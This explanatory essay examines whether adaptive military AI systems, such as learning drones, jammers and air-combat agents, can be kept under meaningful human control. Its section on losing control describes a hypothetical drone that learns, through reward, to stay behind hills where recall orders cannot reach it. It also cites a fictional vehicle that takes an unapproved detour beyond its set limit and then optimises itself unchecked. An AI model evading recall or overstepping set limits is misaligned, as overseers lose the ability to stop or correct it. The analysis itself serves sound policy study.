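# Whether adaptive military learning systems can be kept under meaningful human control

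## What adaptive military systems are and what human control of them means

An adaptive military system is a weapon, vehicle, sensor or radio jammer that learns some of its behaviour. Its software changes through data or practice as well as through reprogramming. Armed forces are testing and fielding such systems for air combat, drones and electronic warfare, which involves jamming an opponent's radars and radios while keeping one's own working. A prominent method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score and shifts towards those that score higher.

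Meaningful human control requires that people understand, direct and limit a weapon's use well enough to answer for its effects. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave a group of government experts two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's legal news report *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

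Learning complicates human control. A commander can study a weapon that behaves the same way every month, but if a weapon's software changes between missions or during one, some of what the commander knew about it may no longer be true.

### Learning by trial and error

Suppose designers are training a small drone in a simulator to intercept other drones. The training repeats one loop many times a second. First, the software receives an observation, which is a set of numbers such as the target's distance and bearing, the drone's own speed and its remaining battery charge. The policy, which is the rule that turns observations into actions, assigns a probability to each available manoeuvre, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The simulator then moves the scene forward by a fraction of a second and returns a reward, a number that the designers define as a stand-in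 for what they want. They might give one point for each metre gained on the target, 100 points for an interception and minus 100 for a crash. Finally, in the policy update, a training program adjusts the policy so that actions with better results become more likely.

A single reward carries little information, because a good turn now may pay off only ten seconds later. Training therefore aims at the sum of rewards over a whole flight, usually with later rewards counting for less:

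G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1. Suppose that in one situation the policy turns left half the time and right half the time, and that the total averages 80 after left turns and 40 after right turns. The average for left turns is 20 above the overall average of 60, so the update raises the probability of turning left slightly, say from 0.50 to 0.52. In many current systems the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and each update changes them a little. After enough flights the drone intercepts well, although no one has written a rule for when it should turn.

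The designers thus know the reward exactly and know the policy mainly through its behaviour. What the reward favours can differ from what they wanted. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a supply vehicle that keeps following one platoon sergeant. A quirk of the reward function has led the vehicle to give familiar data extra weight when it selects a beacon to follow, but soldiers might take this behaviour for attachment, as they would in a dog.

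It also matters when the updates happen. With a fixed policy, they end before the system enters service. The drone may still fly a different path on every mission because it observes different things, but the same observation always produces the same action, or the same probability of each action. With retraining between missions, engineers update the policy using new data, such as recordings of an enemy's latest jamming signals, and load the new version before the next flight. Someone can test that version and reject it, though perhaps with only one night to do so. With learning during use, the system keeps updating its policy while it operates, and no person approves each change. The word "adaptive" can cover all three, but an argument about control that works for a fixed policy may fail for a system that learns during use.

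### Control over what, and by whom?

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from April 2013. The British government had promised parliament that its weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, compared that promise with the defence ministry's doctrine. A 2011 doctrine note described an armed drone that fires based on its own sensors, without human authorisation, as "only a small technical step" away. The note added that such an attack would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 concluded that "human control" could mean almost anything. The group observed that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control".

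The group's own proposal had three parts, all of which applied to individual attacks. Operators and planners need information about the target area, why a system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In the group's view, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each call for fresh thought about target and context.

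Over the next three years the group kept raising the issue in Geneva. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2013) asked states at what point control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful, and a briefing by Article 36 (2015) insisted that control requires more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. Richard Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, drew on joint work with the researcher Heather Roff. By then people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, as *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out. Some now meant control over weapon systems in general, and others meant control over the functions of selecting and attacking targets.

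The meaning of human control determines what a person has to do, and when. Military writers classify forms of control by the human's place in the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target, and the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) gives definitions of this kind.

- **In the loop:** a person takes a direct part in the decision, e.g., by approving each attack. British crews flew the Reaper drone this way in 2012, when every weapon release depended on a command from the crew.
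- **On the loop:** the system carries out attacks by itself while a person supervises with a veto. In the French Crotale air-defence system, software handles detection and tracking, and the operator has a short time in which to override some of its choices, as Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes.
- **Off the loop:** people only set limits beforehand, such as target types, area, duration and number of attacks. These are the mission parameters. After launch nobody can guide or stop the weapon. The Harpy, a munition that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, can work like this.

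Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) notes that the user of a weapon off the loop does not know the specific target or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

In practice, levels of human control can be hard to tell apart. A UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in March 2020 to attack without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator performs every mission, but Bode notes that its earlier advertising offered "both autonomous and manual modes". A jammed radio link can also turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one within seconds. For this reason, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, treats the lost link as a special case.

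None of these arrangements determines when a system learns. A weapon off the loop may have a fixed policy, and a targeting aid could learn during use while an officer still approves every strike. The officer might then no longer know why the aid recommends one target over another.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an influential account of what makes control meaningful and not just nominal. It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action, in the sense that matters for blame, if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a stranger and still stay indoors. We excuse them because the process behind their behavior fails to respond to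 those reasons. The paper extends both requirements from one mind to a whole arrangement of designers, commanders, operators and machines.

Their tracking condition requires that a system respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A system that gives correct results meets this condition only if it would have behaved differently had the facts or the commander's reasons been different. If children are near a target, for example, its output has to differ from what it would have been without them. Their example of failure is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software was detecting the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

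Learning affects whether a system meets this condition. A policy responds to whatever raised the reward in training, which may be the military vehicle or the type of road where the simulator placed it. If the test scenes resemble the training scenes, the policy can score well in either case. The error appears under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in training. More learning can also correct the error, since a few hundred huskies in snow would break the false link. Each update may therefore improve tracking or damage it, and because the condition requires verification, the system has to be checked again after each update.

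The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who properly understood what it does and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be present at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who defers to an automatic collision-avoidance system relies on the engineers and inspectors who prepared it, and if the pilot is not at fault, responsibility may trace back to them.

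With a fixed policy, a test team can study the same behaviour that operators will later meet. With retraining between missions, the person who approves the new version can be the one who understands it, given enough time. Learning during use makes the condition harder to meet, because nobody has examined the policy as it stands at the moment of the attack. Responsibility is then traced back to whoever allowed the learning, much as responsibility for a drunk driver's crash is traced back to the decision to start drinking. We could blame that person, but they understood at most how the system learns, and the condition requires someone who understood what it would do. This argument rests on the definitions and has not been tested, and much would depend on how far the policy can drift within a single mission.

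### The rival wordings

Forty-two states used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses it, including in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Other governments prefer other terms, and the differences are substantive.

US Pentagon directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, a professional discussion site of the Australian Army, compares the directive with the policies of other allies. The requirement falls mainly on design and training. As Wood summarises it, a weapon must, among other things, be readily understandable to trained operators, show its status and have clear procedures for switching it on and off. Nobody has to approve each attack, and a commander may exercise judgment before launch.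 The scope of the directive is also in dispute. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For a learning system, the hardest requirement to meet is arguably that trained operators can readily understand the weapon, since an update can make their training out of date.

The current phrase in the UN talks is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", from the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft of the government experts who work on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The wording keeps both "judgement" and "control" and lets the required degree vary with context. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea might need less supervision than a drone over a town. Wood suspects that some states came to find the older phrase too political. Human Rights Watch's *Statement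 to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) focuses less on the label than on the deletion of a line from an earlier draft, which called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. That line would have been the hardest part of the UN wording for a system that keeps changing to satisfy.

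Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". They argue that direct control gives up the speed armies want from autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy will jam. Their model is mission command, a practice with Prussian roots in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the rest.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails in a radio dead zone, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.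 Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative, which is easy to accept when the vehicle is carrying a casualty. If it were carrying a warhead, an unapproved step beyond the set limit during a communications failure would be exactly what advocates of control want to exclude. After the mission the vehicle also reviews its own performance to "optimise its own systems", with no mention of a person checking the result. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a pillar of mission command, does not carry over to machines.

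### Too vague, or too demanding?

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) argues that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to be of practical use. Some people take "meaningful" to require a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who coded part of the targeting software long before the battle. He also finds the term too passive, because an army could satisfy it with "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". He proposes "mindful" control instead, in which the user is present, attentive and deliberate.

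The vagueness is real, but it has limits. Reviews of the literature that Hepworth and colleagues summarise find four elements in most definitions:

- operators with enough training and clear information
- a means of intervening, and enough time to use it
- testing that establishes predictable and reliable behaviour
- accountability from design to retirement

An inspector could check each of these. NATO's research organisation offers a more detailed list of 17 possible methods, ranging from technical design to organisational training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Besides, the law of war already relies on open standards. It forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm but has no formula for deciding what is excessive.

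Wood makes the opposite complaint, that some definitions of meaningful human control are in effect a ban. If a person must control every attack as it happens, anti-missile systems that navies have used for decades are impermissible, and so are many simpler weapons. He also rejects part of the tracking condition. A thermostat's owner controls it even though it does not respond to news that a sick colleague is about to visit. He thinks that people, not the device, must respond to moral reasons, and that they can do so by setting limits in advance. He describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibration but cannot tell them from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or from farmland during working hours.

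This is a good reply for many existing weapons, and the two camps may be closer than the word "ban" suggests. Article 36 acknowledged in 2013 that ship-mounted anti-missile systems already fire automatically, and that the case for their lawfulness depends on the operator understanding the sensors and controlling where and for how long the systems run. But in another paper the group went further and asked for "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack", and the two camps do disagree about that.

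In a footnote, Wood states that his argument assumes people have ultimate control over the weapon's program, and that this rules out systems that can learn in the field. The commander can plan around the bulldozers only because somebody knows about the confusion, so if a system is retrained between missions, the argument holds only if testers find the new version's weaknesses before the commander draws the map. Physical limits are more reliable, because a drone with a range of five miles cannot strike a city fifty miles away, however much it learns.

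### Two ways of losing control

In a supervision failure, people lose control because they lack the time, information or attention to intervene, although the system does nothing to stop them. This can happen even with a system that does not learn. An air-defence operator may have little to do for hours and then have a couple of seconds to allow or forbid a launch, based on a display they only half understand. Bode finds such problems among the causes of real disasters, drawing on the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two cases of friendly fire during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

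Resistance to control differs in that the system itself acts to avoid being stopped or corrected. A drone might, for example, earn reward for every target it finds, so a recall order stops it from earning more by ending the flight. If on some training flights the drone happens to pass behind a hill that blocks the recall signal, it keeps flying and earns more reward. The training updates then make it more likely to fly behind hills. This requires only that the drone keep earning reward when the order doesn't reach it, not that it fear being switched off. Even an alert, well-informed operator with plenty of time could be unable to call it back.

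Supervision failure and resistance can look identical from the ground. A drone may fly on after a recall order because of enemy jamming, or perhaps because of what it learned. One way to tell would be to retrain the drone so that a successful recall doesn't reduce its reward, and see whether it still flies on. The evidence for supervision failure includes accidents with weapons in service, while the case for resistance rests on simulations, experiments with other kinds of AI system, and theoretical argument. A clearer display or a second operator may prevent a supervision failure, but neither will bring back a drone that has learned to stay out of radio range.

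## When and how military systems learn

During training flights, the hypothetical drone learned to stay out of radio range, so a test team could have found this behavior and rejected that version before any mission. If the drone had learned it during operations, nobody would have had that chance. Human control over an adaptive system therefore depends a good deal on when its policy changes, which public accounts often leave vague.

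### Reacting with a fixed policy

A system with a fixed policy can still react within milliseconds. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes policies trained for air combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fight at long distance with radar and missiles. In the simulator, two blue F-16s approach two red ones head-on from 20 to 60 nautical miles away. The reward rises when the blue aircraft point at red ones that are pointing elsewhere, and it rises further if blue also has the advantage in speed. The policy sets a heading and an airspeed, holds them for about five seconds, then sets new ones. Training took three to seven hours, depending mainly on the algorithm. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings of the best policy recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training.

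Dantas and colleagues replaced only one branch of a hand-written decision tree, the one for engaging the enemy, with a learned component. They left the branches for avoiding collisions, reacting to threats and returning to base as programmers had written them, which in their view kept the system inspectable.

Test results for a fixed policy stay valid until someone loads a new version, but they may not carry over to a real battle. These fights took place only in simulation and at constant altitude, against red aircraft that followed expert-written rules and never adapted. Dantas and colleagues warn that the policy may be overfitted to a predictable opponent.

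A fixed policy with a memory can look as if it is learning. In a second experiment, Dantas and colleagues trained networks to imitate a pilot's control inputs, using 30 recordings of an attack manoeuvre flown in a simulator. A simple network had no memory, while a second kind took in the last five moments. With full information, the simple network accounted for 73% of the variation in the pilot's inputs and the network with memory for 97%. Without data on speeds, turn rates and accelerations, the figures fell to 32% and 67%. The recent past presumably supplied some of the missing information about motion. Yet the adjustable numbers in the network with memory stayed the same once training ended, so the same five moments would always produce the same output. Someone on the ground who sees an aircraft respond to an event from a few seconds earlier therefore can't tell from that alone whether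 its policy has changed.

### Retraining between missions

*Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article by West, Keene and colleagues for the Australian Army's research centre, bases its concept of adaptation on updates made between missions, ideally within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. It describes adapting during contact with the enemy as a possible ambition, but "unrealistic with current technology".

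One wartime example comes from Ukraine. In mid-2022 Ukrainian units were using small drones with image-recognition software to find Russian troops, and the Russians responded with new camouflage and decoys that confused the software. Ukrainian soldiers worked with volunteer technicians elsewhere, who retrained the model on fresh pictures of the camouflage. Within days, a software patch let the drones detect the positions again. Image-recognition software usually learns from labelled pictures rather than from a reward, but it raises the same questions about timing and inspection.

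Someone could have checked that patch before it went out, but West and colleagues point out that nobody was required to. They also note that if each unit relies on its own volunteers, drones of the same type may end up behaving differently. The Australian forces have the opposite problem in peacetime. A unit that finds a fault in a model typically can't change the software without triggering several stages of certification, and no standing team is responsible for modifying robots in the field.

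West and colleagues also describe an exercise in which US Marines evaded an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. They argue that if the system had been retrained overnight, these tricks would have worked for only one day. This is plausible but conjecture, since they report no retraining after the exercise.

### Learning during use: a radio under jamming

When a system learns during use, engineers can at best reconstruct afterwards how its policy changed, and only if the system kept a log and came back.

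The simplest version needs only one line of arithmetic. Suppose a military radio sends 1,000 short pulses a second and can use either of two channels. It keeps a rating Q for each and always transmits on the channel with the higher rating. After every pulse it receives a reward r, which is 1 if the pulse got through and 0 if it did not, and it corrects the rating of the channel it has just used:

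Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The new rating is the old one plus a fraction α (alpha) of the gap between the result and the old rating. Suppose α is 0.2, the current channel has worked perfectly and is rated 1, and the alternative is rated 0.5. An enemy then starts jamming the current channel, so every pulse on it earns 0.

| Jammed pulses so far | Current channel | Alternative | Next pulse goes out on |
|---|---|---|---|
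| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | current channel |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | current channel |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | current channel |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.50 | current channel |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.50 | alternative |

The radio switches after four pulses, or 4 milliseconds. Starting from 1, the rating after n jammed pulses is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the designers can set how fast the radio responds by choosing α. With α at 0.5 it would switch after two pulses, and with α at 0.05 after fourteen. The two-pulse radio would escape jamming sooner, but it would also abandon a good channel after two pulses of ordinary interference.

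A programmer could have written "switch after four failures" and got the same result in this case, but not if the radio had a different history. If earlier interference had left the current channel's rating at 0.6, a single jammed pulse would lower it to 0.48 and the radio would switch at once. An engineer who knows the formula therefore can't predict the next move without also knowing the current ratings. A display could show this radio's two ratings, but displaying the millions of numbers in a neural network would help nobody.

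The example also shows how an enemy can exploit learning. After the switch, the first channel is rated 0.41 and the alternative 0.50. If the enemy then jams the alternative, one pulse lowers its rating to 0.40 and the radio returns to the first channel. An enemy who has worked out the rule can steer the radio with a few milliseconds of jamming, perhaps onto a channel where he is listening. If the jamming stops, the first channel keeps its low rating until the radio uses it again, because only the channel in use gets a new score. To find out whether a channel has recovered, the radio must occasionally send a pulse on it even though another channel is rated higher. Engineers call this exploration, and it is a normal part of reinforcement learning.

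### What is public about adaptive radar and jamming

Military aircraft have traditionally carried a threat library, a stored list of known radar signals with a response to each. When an aircraft meets a signal that is not on the list, specialists have to record it, study it and write a new entry. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency for high-risk projects, set out to shorten this work with two programmes. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, which began in 2010, dealt with enemy radio communications, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, which began in 2012, dealt with radars. In both, software was meant to characterise an unfamiliar signal, devise a countermeasure during the mission and judge from the enemy's transmissions whether it was working. That judgement corresponds to r in the radio example.

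These were research aims, and they do not show that any jammer in service learns this way. The armed forces also have good reason to keep such learning secret, since an enemy who knows how a jammer learns can mislead it.

West and colleagues, in an article whose sources run to 2025, describe a slower practice that leaves people in charge of each change. Electronic-warfare aircraft receive new mission data and threat libraries in or near the theatre of operations. In Australia, a Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Unit routinely writes these files for deployed aircraft, and West and colleagues propose a similar unit for robots and AI. They also describe a NATO exercise in which jamming cut the radio links of a group of robotic vehicles. Overnight, technicians fitted an optical link and modules that used other frequencies, so the force adapted within a day without any machine learning.

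Some military systems can't even be adjusted manually. West and colleagues ask readers to consider a counter-drone jammer whose frequency band and power the operator can't change in the field. Once the enemy switches its drones to another frequency, the jammer is useless. Making those two settings adjustable would help a commander a lot, even without machine learning.

### The X-62A flights

The public evidence on air combat is far better than that on electronic warfare, and most of it comes from one aircraft, the X-62A VISTA. This heavily modified two-seat F-16 can imitate other aircraft in flight, and the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA used it for Air Combat Evolution, a programme to develop AI agents (software that flies the aircraft) for dogfighting, which is combat within visual range. The programme started in simulators, where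 an agent won all five of its fights against a human pilot in the 2020 AlphaDogfight contest.

Developers uploaded their AI agents to the real X-62A aircraft in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. DARPA's agents fought computer-generated opponents at close range, and agents from a separate Air Force research programme fought a simulated adversary at long range, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

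In September 2023, AI agents spent two weeks flying the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents flew defensively at first and later made nose-to-nose passes, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor its systems and switch between agents. Defense News reports that they never had to take over and that officials declined to say how often the AI won.

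The programme made 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, too few to reveal rare failures. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. That is an impressive amount of engineering work, but the number of lines changed is a poor measure of learning, because training can change a whole policy without anyone rewriting a line of code.

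The pace of retraining matters more here. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, changed the flight-control software overnight and had the aircraft ready to fly the next morning. An official of the long-range programme told AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, that the aircraft's safety trip system let the team update agents from flight data and fly the new ones within hours without raising airworthiness problems. Defense News reports that the dogfighting team learned to upload adapted software to the jet quickly, sometimes in flight.

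Tests of the X-62A have since gone beyond dogfights. On 2 May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat while AI flew the jet at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed aircraft (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The Aviationist reported in February 2026 that Lockheed Martin had tested an agent for evading missiles on the X-62A. In April 2026 agents used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept other aircraft, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026).

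The infrared tests are a step towards real combat because the agent worked from what a sensor on the aircraft detected. The next phase of an upgrade programme will add a radar, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. This will give the agents another source of observations, which is different from installing a radar that itself learns.

The work has also spread to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had added a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use a group of these aircraft to test several agents, and later to have human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

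### Centaur

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing have flown Helsing's Centaur, an AI agent for combat beyond visual range, in a Gripen E, a fighter type in production. The first flight was on 28 May 2025. On the third, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a crew. Saab (2025) says that the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, and in some runs cut off the data from command and control to test how Centaur would cope. The agent flew the manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons. A Saab executive said that the pilot "is still the commander of the aircraft", as quoted in TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

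Helsing trains Centaur by reinforcement learning, according to GovCon Exec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. Antoine Bordes, who leads Helsing's work on AI, put Centaur's experience at around 50 pilot-years, accumulated in a few hours. Centaur gained this experience in simulation, although TWZ links the figure to the third flight, which could suggest that it learned in the air.

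The results Saab published in June 2025 cover the first three flights. The company said the team would analyse the flight data, continue training the agent and fly another series later that year. A later trial might pit two Gripens with AI against two crewed opponents, but only in a simulator. Centaur is part of a wider effort at Saab to cut software turnaround from months and years to days and weeks, as Jennings reports in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*.

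### Were the policies fixed in flight?

The X-62A's agents and Centaur probably did not learn during flight, although neither the US Air Force nor Saab has said so outright in its public accounts of these flights. The evidence is indirect. Engineers retrained the X-62A's agents on the ground and loaded the results, which would have been less urgent if the agents had been improving in the air. The pilots also switched between agents to compare them, which is hard to do meaningfully if each agent keeps changing. Saab planned to continue Centaur's training after the flights, and Bordes named as a key success "the fact that we can change and update" the model, describing changes made by the developers.

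The amount of data needed also makes learning in flight unlikely. Dantas and colleagues trained each policy for 500,000 steps of about five seconds, or roughly 29 days of uninterrupted combat, for a task much simpler than a real fight. Two weeks of test flights would supply a small fraction of that. Learning in flight can't be ruled out, however, because an agent already trained in simulation needs less data to adjust.

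The in-flight uploads to the X-62A are a borderline case. The software changed during a flight, but people had prepared the new version and chosen to load it, so this still counts as human retraining. The time between changing a policy and using it can shrink from a night to minutes, which leaves less time for inspection. That was tolerable on a test aircraft because two safety pilots had an independent means of disengaging the AI, but a drone has no pilots on board.

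### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones have reportedly killed people without a human choosing the individual target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts and officials think nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted any radio signal. The drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator.

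The computer in the drone that hit the city was not encrypted, so the investigators could read its contents. They found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. Apparently an operator sets a destination, such as a petrol station, and the drone itself picks the exact target, such as a propane tank, on the approach. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that this drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

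Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these three deaths were the first Russia has caused without a human in the loop. The account comes from one side in the war, though the physical evidence is fairly strong. The Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

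There is much less evidence for an earlier case. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had sent ten autonomous quadcopters against Russian positions near Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. He told New Scientist that there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. Crews later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy alone and notes that Ukraine officially fields no system that selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

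Nothing in these reports indicates that the drones learned during use. Investigators describe the Zaporizhzhia drone as relying on earlier training and stored images, which suggests that it did not. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that machine-learning systems can "adapt in real time" and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. Some systems may do this, but the article offers no evidence that either group of drones did. A fixed policy can also surprise its designers, because they never saw every situation in which it would be used.

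There is also a practical reason to doubt it. A drone that destroys itself on impact also destroys the computer that could have learned from the result. Without an antenna, it can't pass anything on to the next drone either. Its software might still adjust to the light or the terrain before impact.

Learning from these attacks happens between flights. Investigators found similar wreckage earlier, and Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so their developers have had time to compare results and load new versions. On the Ukrainian side, more than 100 companies now have access to combat footage for training AI to hunt enemy drones, according to a June 2026 post reproduced by Tom's Hardware. No human could have intervened at the last moment to save the people who died at the petrol station, but the policy was probably fixed during the flight, so the drones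 in Ukraine are evidence about autonomy rather than learning.

### Why learning during use is rare

None of the aircraft and drones above is known to have changed its own policy during a mission. Few military systems in service, if any, seem to learn during use, except perhaps in electronic warfare, where secrecy prevents a count.

Armed forces want systems that learn while in use because retraining on the ground causes delays. In 2022, Ukrainian drones had trouble seeing camouflaged positions for days, and the soldiers who depended on them had to fight in the meantime. Jamming can lengthen the delay by blocking the link through which a new version would arrive. West and colleagues write that the faster the adaptation, the greater the tactical advantage. If both sides retrain overnight, the side whose systems also learn during the day would gain an edge, provided the changes are improvements.

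Engineers have reason to doubt that military systems would be allowed to learn during combat. In a simulator the reward is exact, but in combat a system has to estimate it. A failed radio pulse may have been blocked by a jammer or a hill, and a missile that disappears from the screen may or may not have hit. Exploration is also more dangerous for an agent flying an aircraft, which could crash if the agent tries a worse manoeuvre, than for a radio, which loses only a millisecond by trying a worse channel. A network uses the same adjustable numbers in many situations, so an update that helps against today's opponent can spoil a manoeuvre that worked yesterday. If ten drones learn separately, the commander soon has ten different policies to understand.

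Aviation was wary of machine learning even without these problems. Kohler writes that machine learning was historically prohibited because of its high risk and the lack of independent control, and the X-62A flights were the first use of machine-learning autonomy in flight-critical systems. Engineers hesitated for a long time over policies they could test in advance, so they are unlikely to welcome policies that change after take-off.

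These objections are weakest in electronic warfare. Feedback can arrive a thousand times a second, a wrong choice of channel does little harm, and designers can restrict learning to a few numbers. The radio in the example can change its ratings any number of times, but it can transmit only on the channels on its list. A jammer that devises its own waveforms can learn many more behaviors that its designers did not expect, and it can disrupt friendly or civilian radio traffic as well as the enemy's.

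## Supervising a system that acts faster than people can

The aircraft and drones in public reports probably all flew with policies that did not change in flight, but they can still be hard to supervise. To stop a weapon's mistake, a person has to notice it, understand it and act before the damage is done, and a fast system can leave too little time for this.

### Seconds per decision

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 83 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in 28. The crew can't use all of that time to decide, because their interceptor has to meet the missile at a safe distance from the ship. If this takes 20 seconds, they have about a minute to decide in the first case and eight seconds in the second. An officer can press a button in eight seconds, but would hardly have time to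 find out whether an odd radar track is a returning aircraft with a broken transponder.

Several alerts at once reduce the time further. Suppose one supervisor checks alerts in order of arrival. The alerts come at random, and the checks take 12 seconds on average, though some take much longer. Each alert waits for those ahead of it and then for its own check. If N alerts are ahead of it on average and a check takes s, the total time T is s(N + 1). N also equals the arrival rate λ (lambda) multiplied by T, since alerts that stay longer pile up. Combining the two gives

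T = s/(1 − λs)

| Alerts per minute | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average time to clear an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 80% | 60 seconds |
| 4.75 | 95% | 240 seconds |
| more than 5 | 100% | backlog grows without end |

Raising the rate from 4 alerts a minute to 4.75, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples the average delay. Individual delays also vary widely. In this model, at 4 alerts a minute, one alert in four takes more than 83 seconds to clear, by which time the slower missile would already have hit. At 4.75 alerts a minute, about seven in ten take that long.

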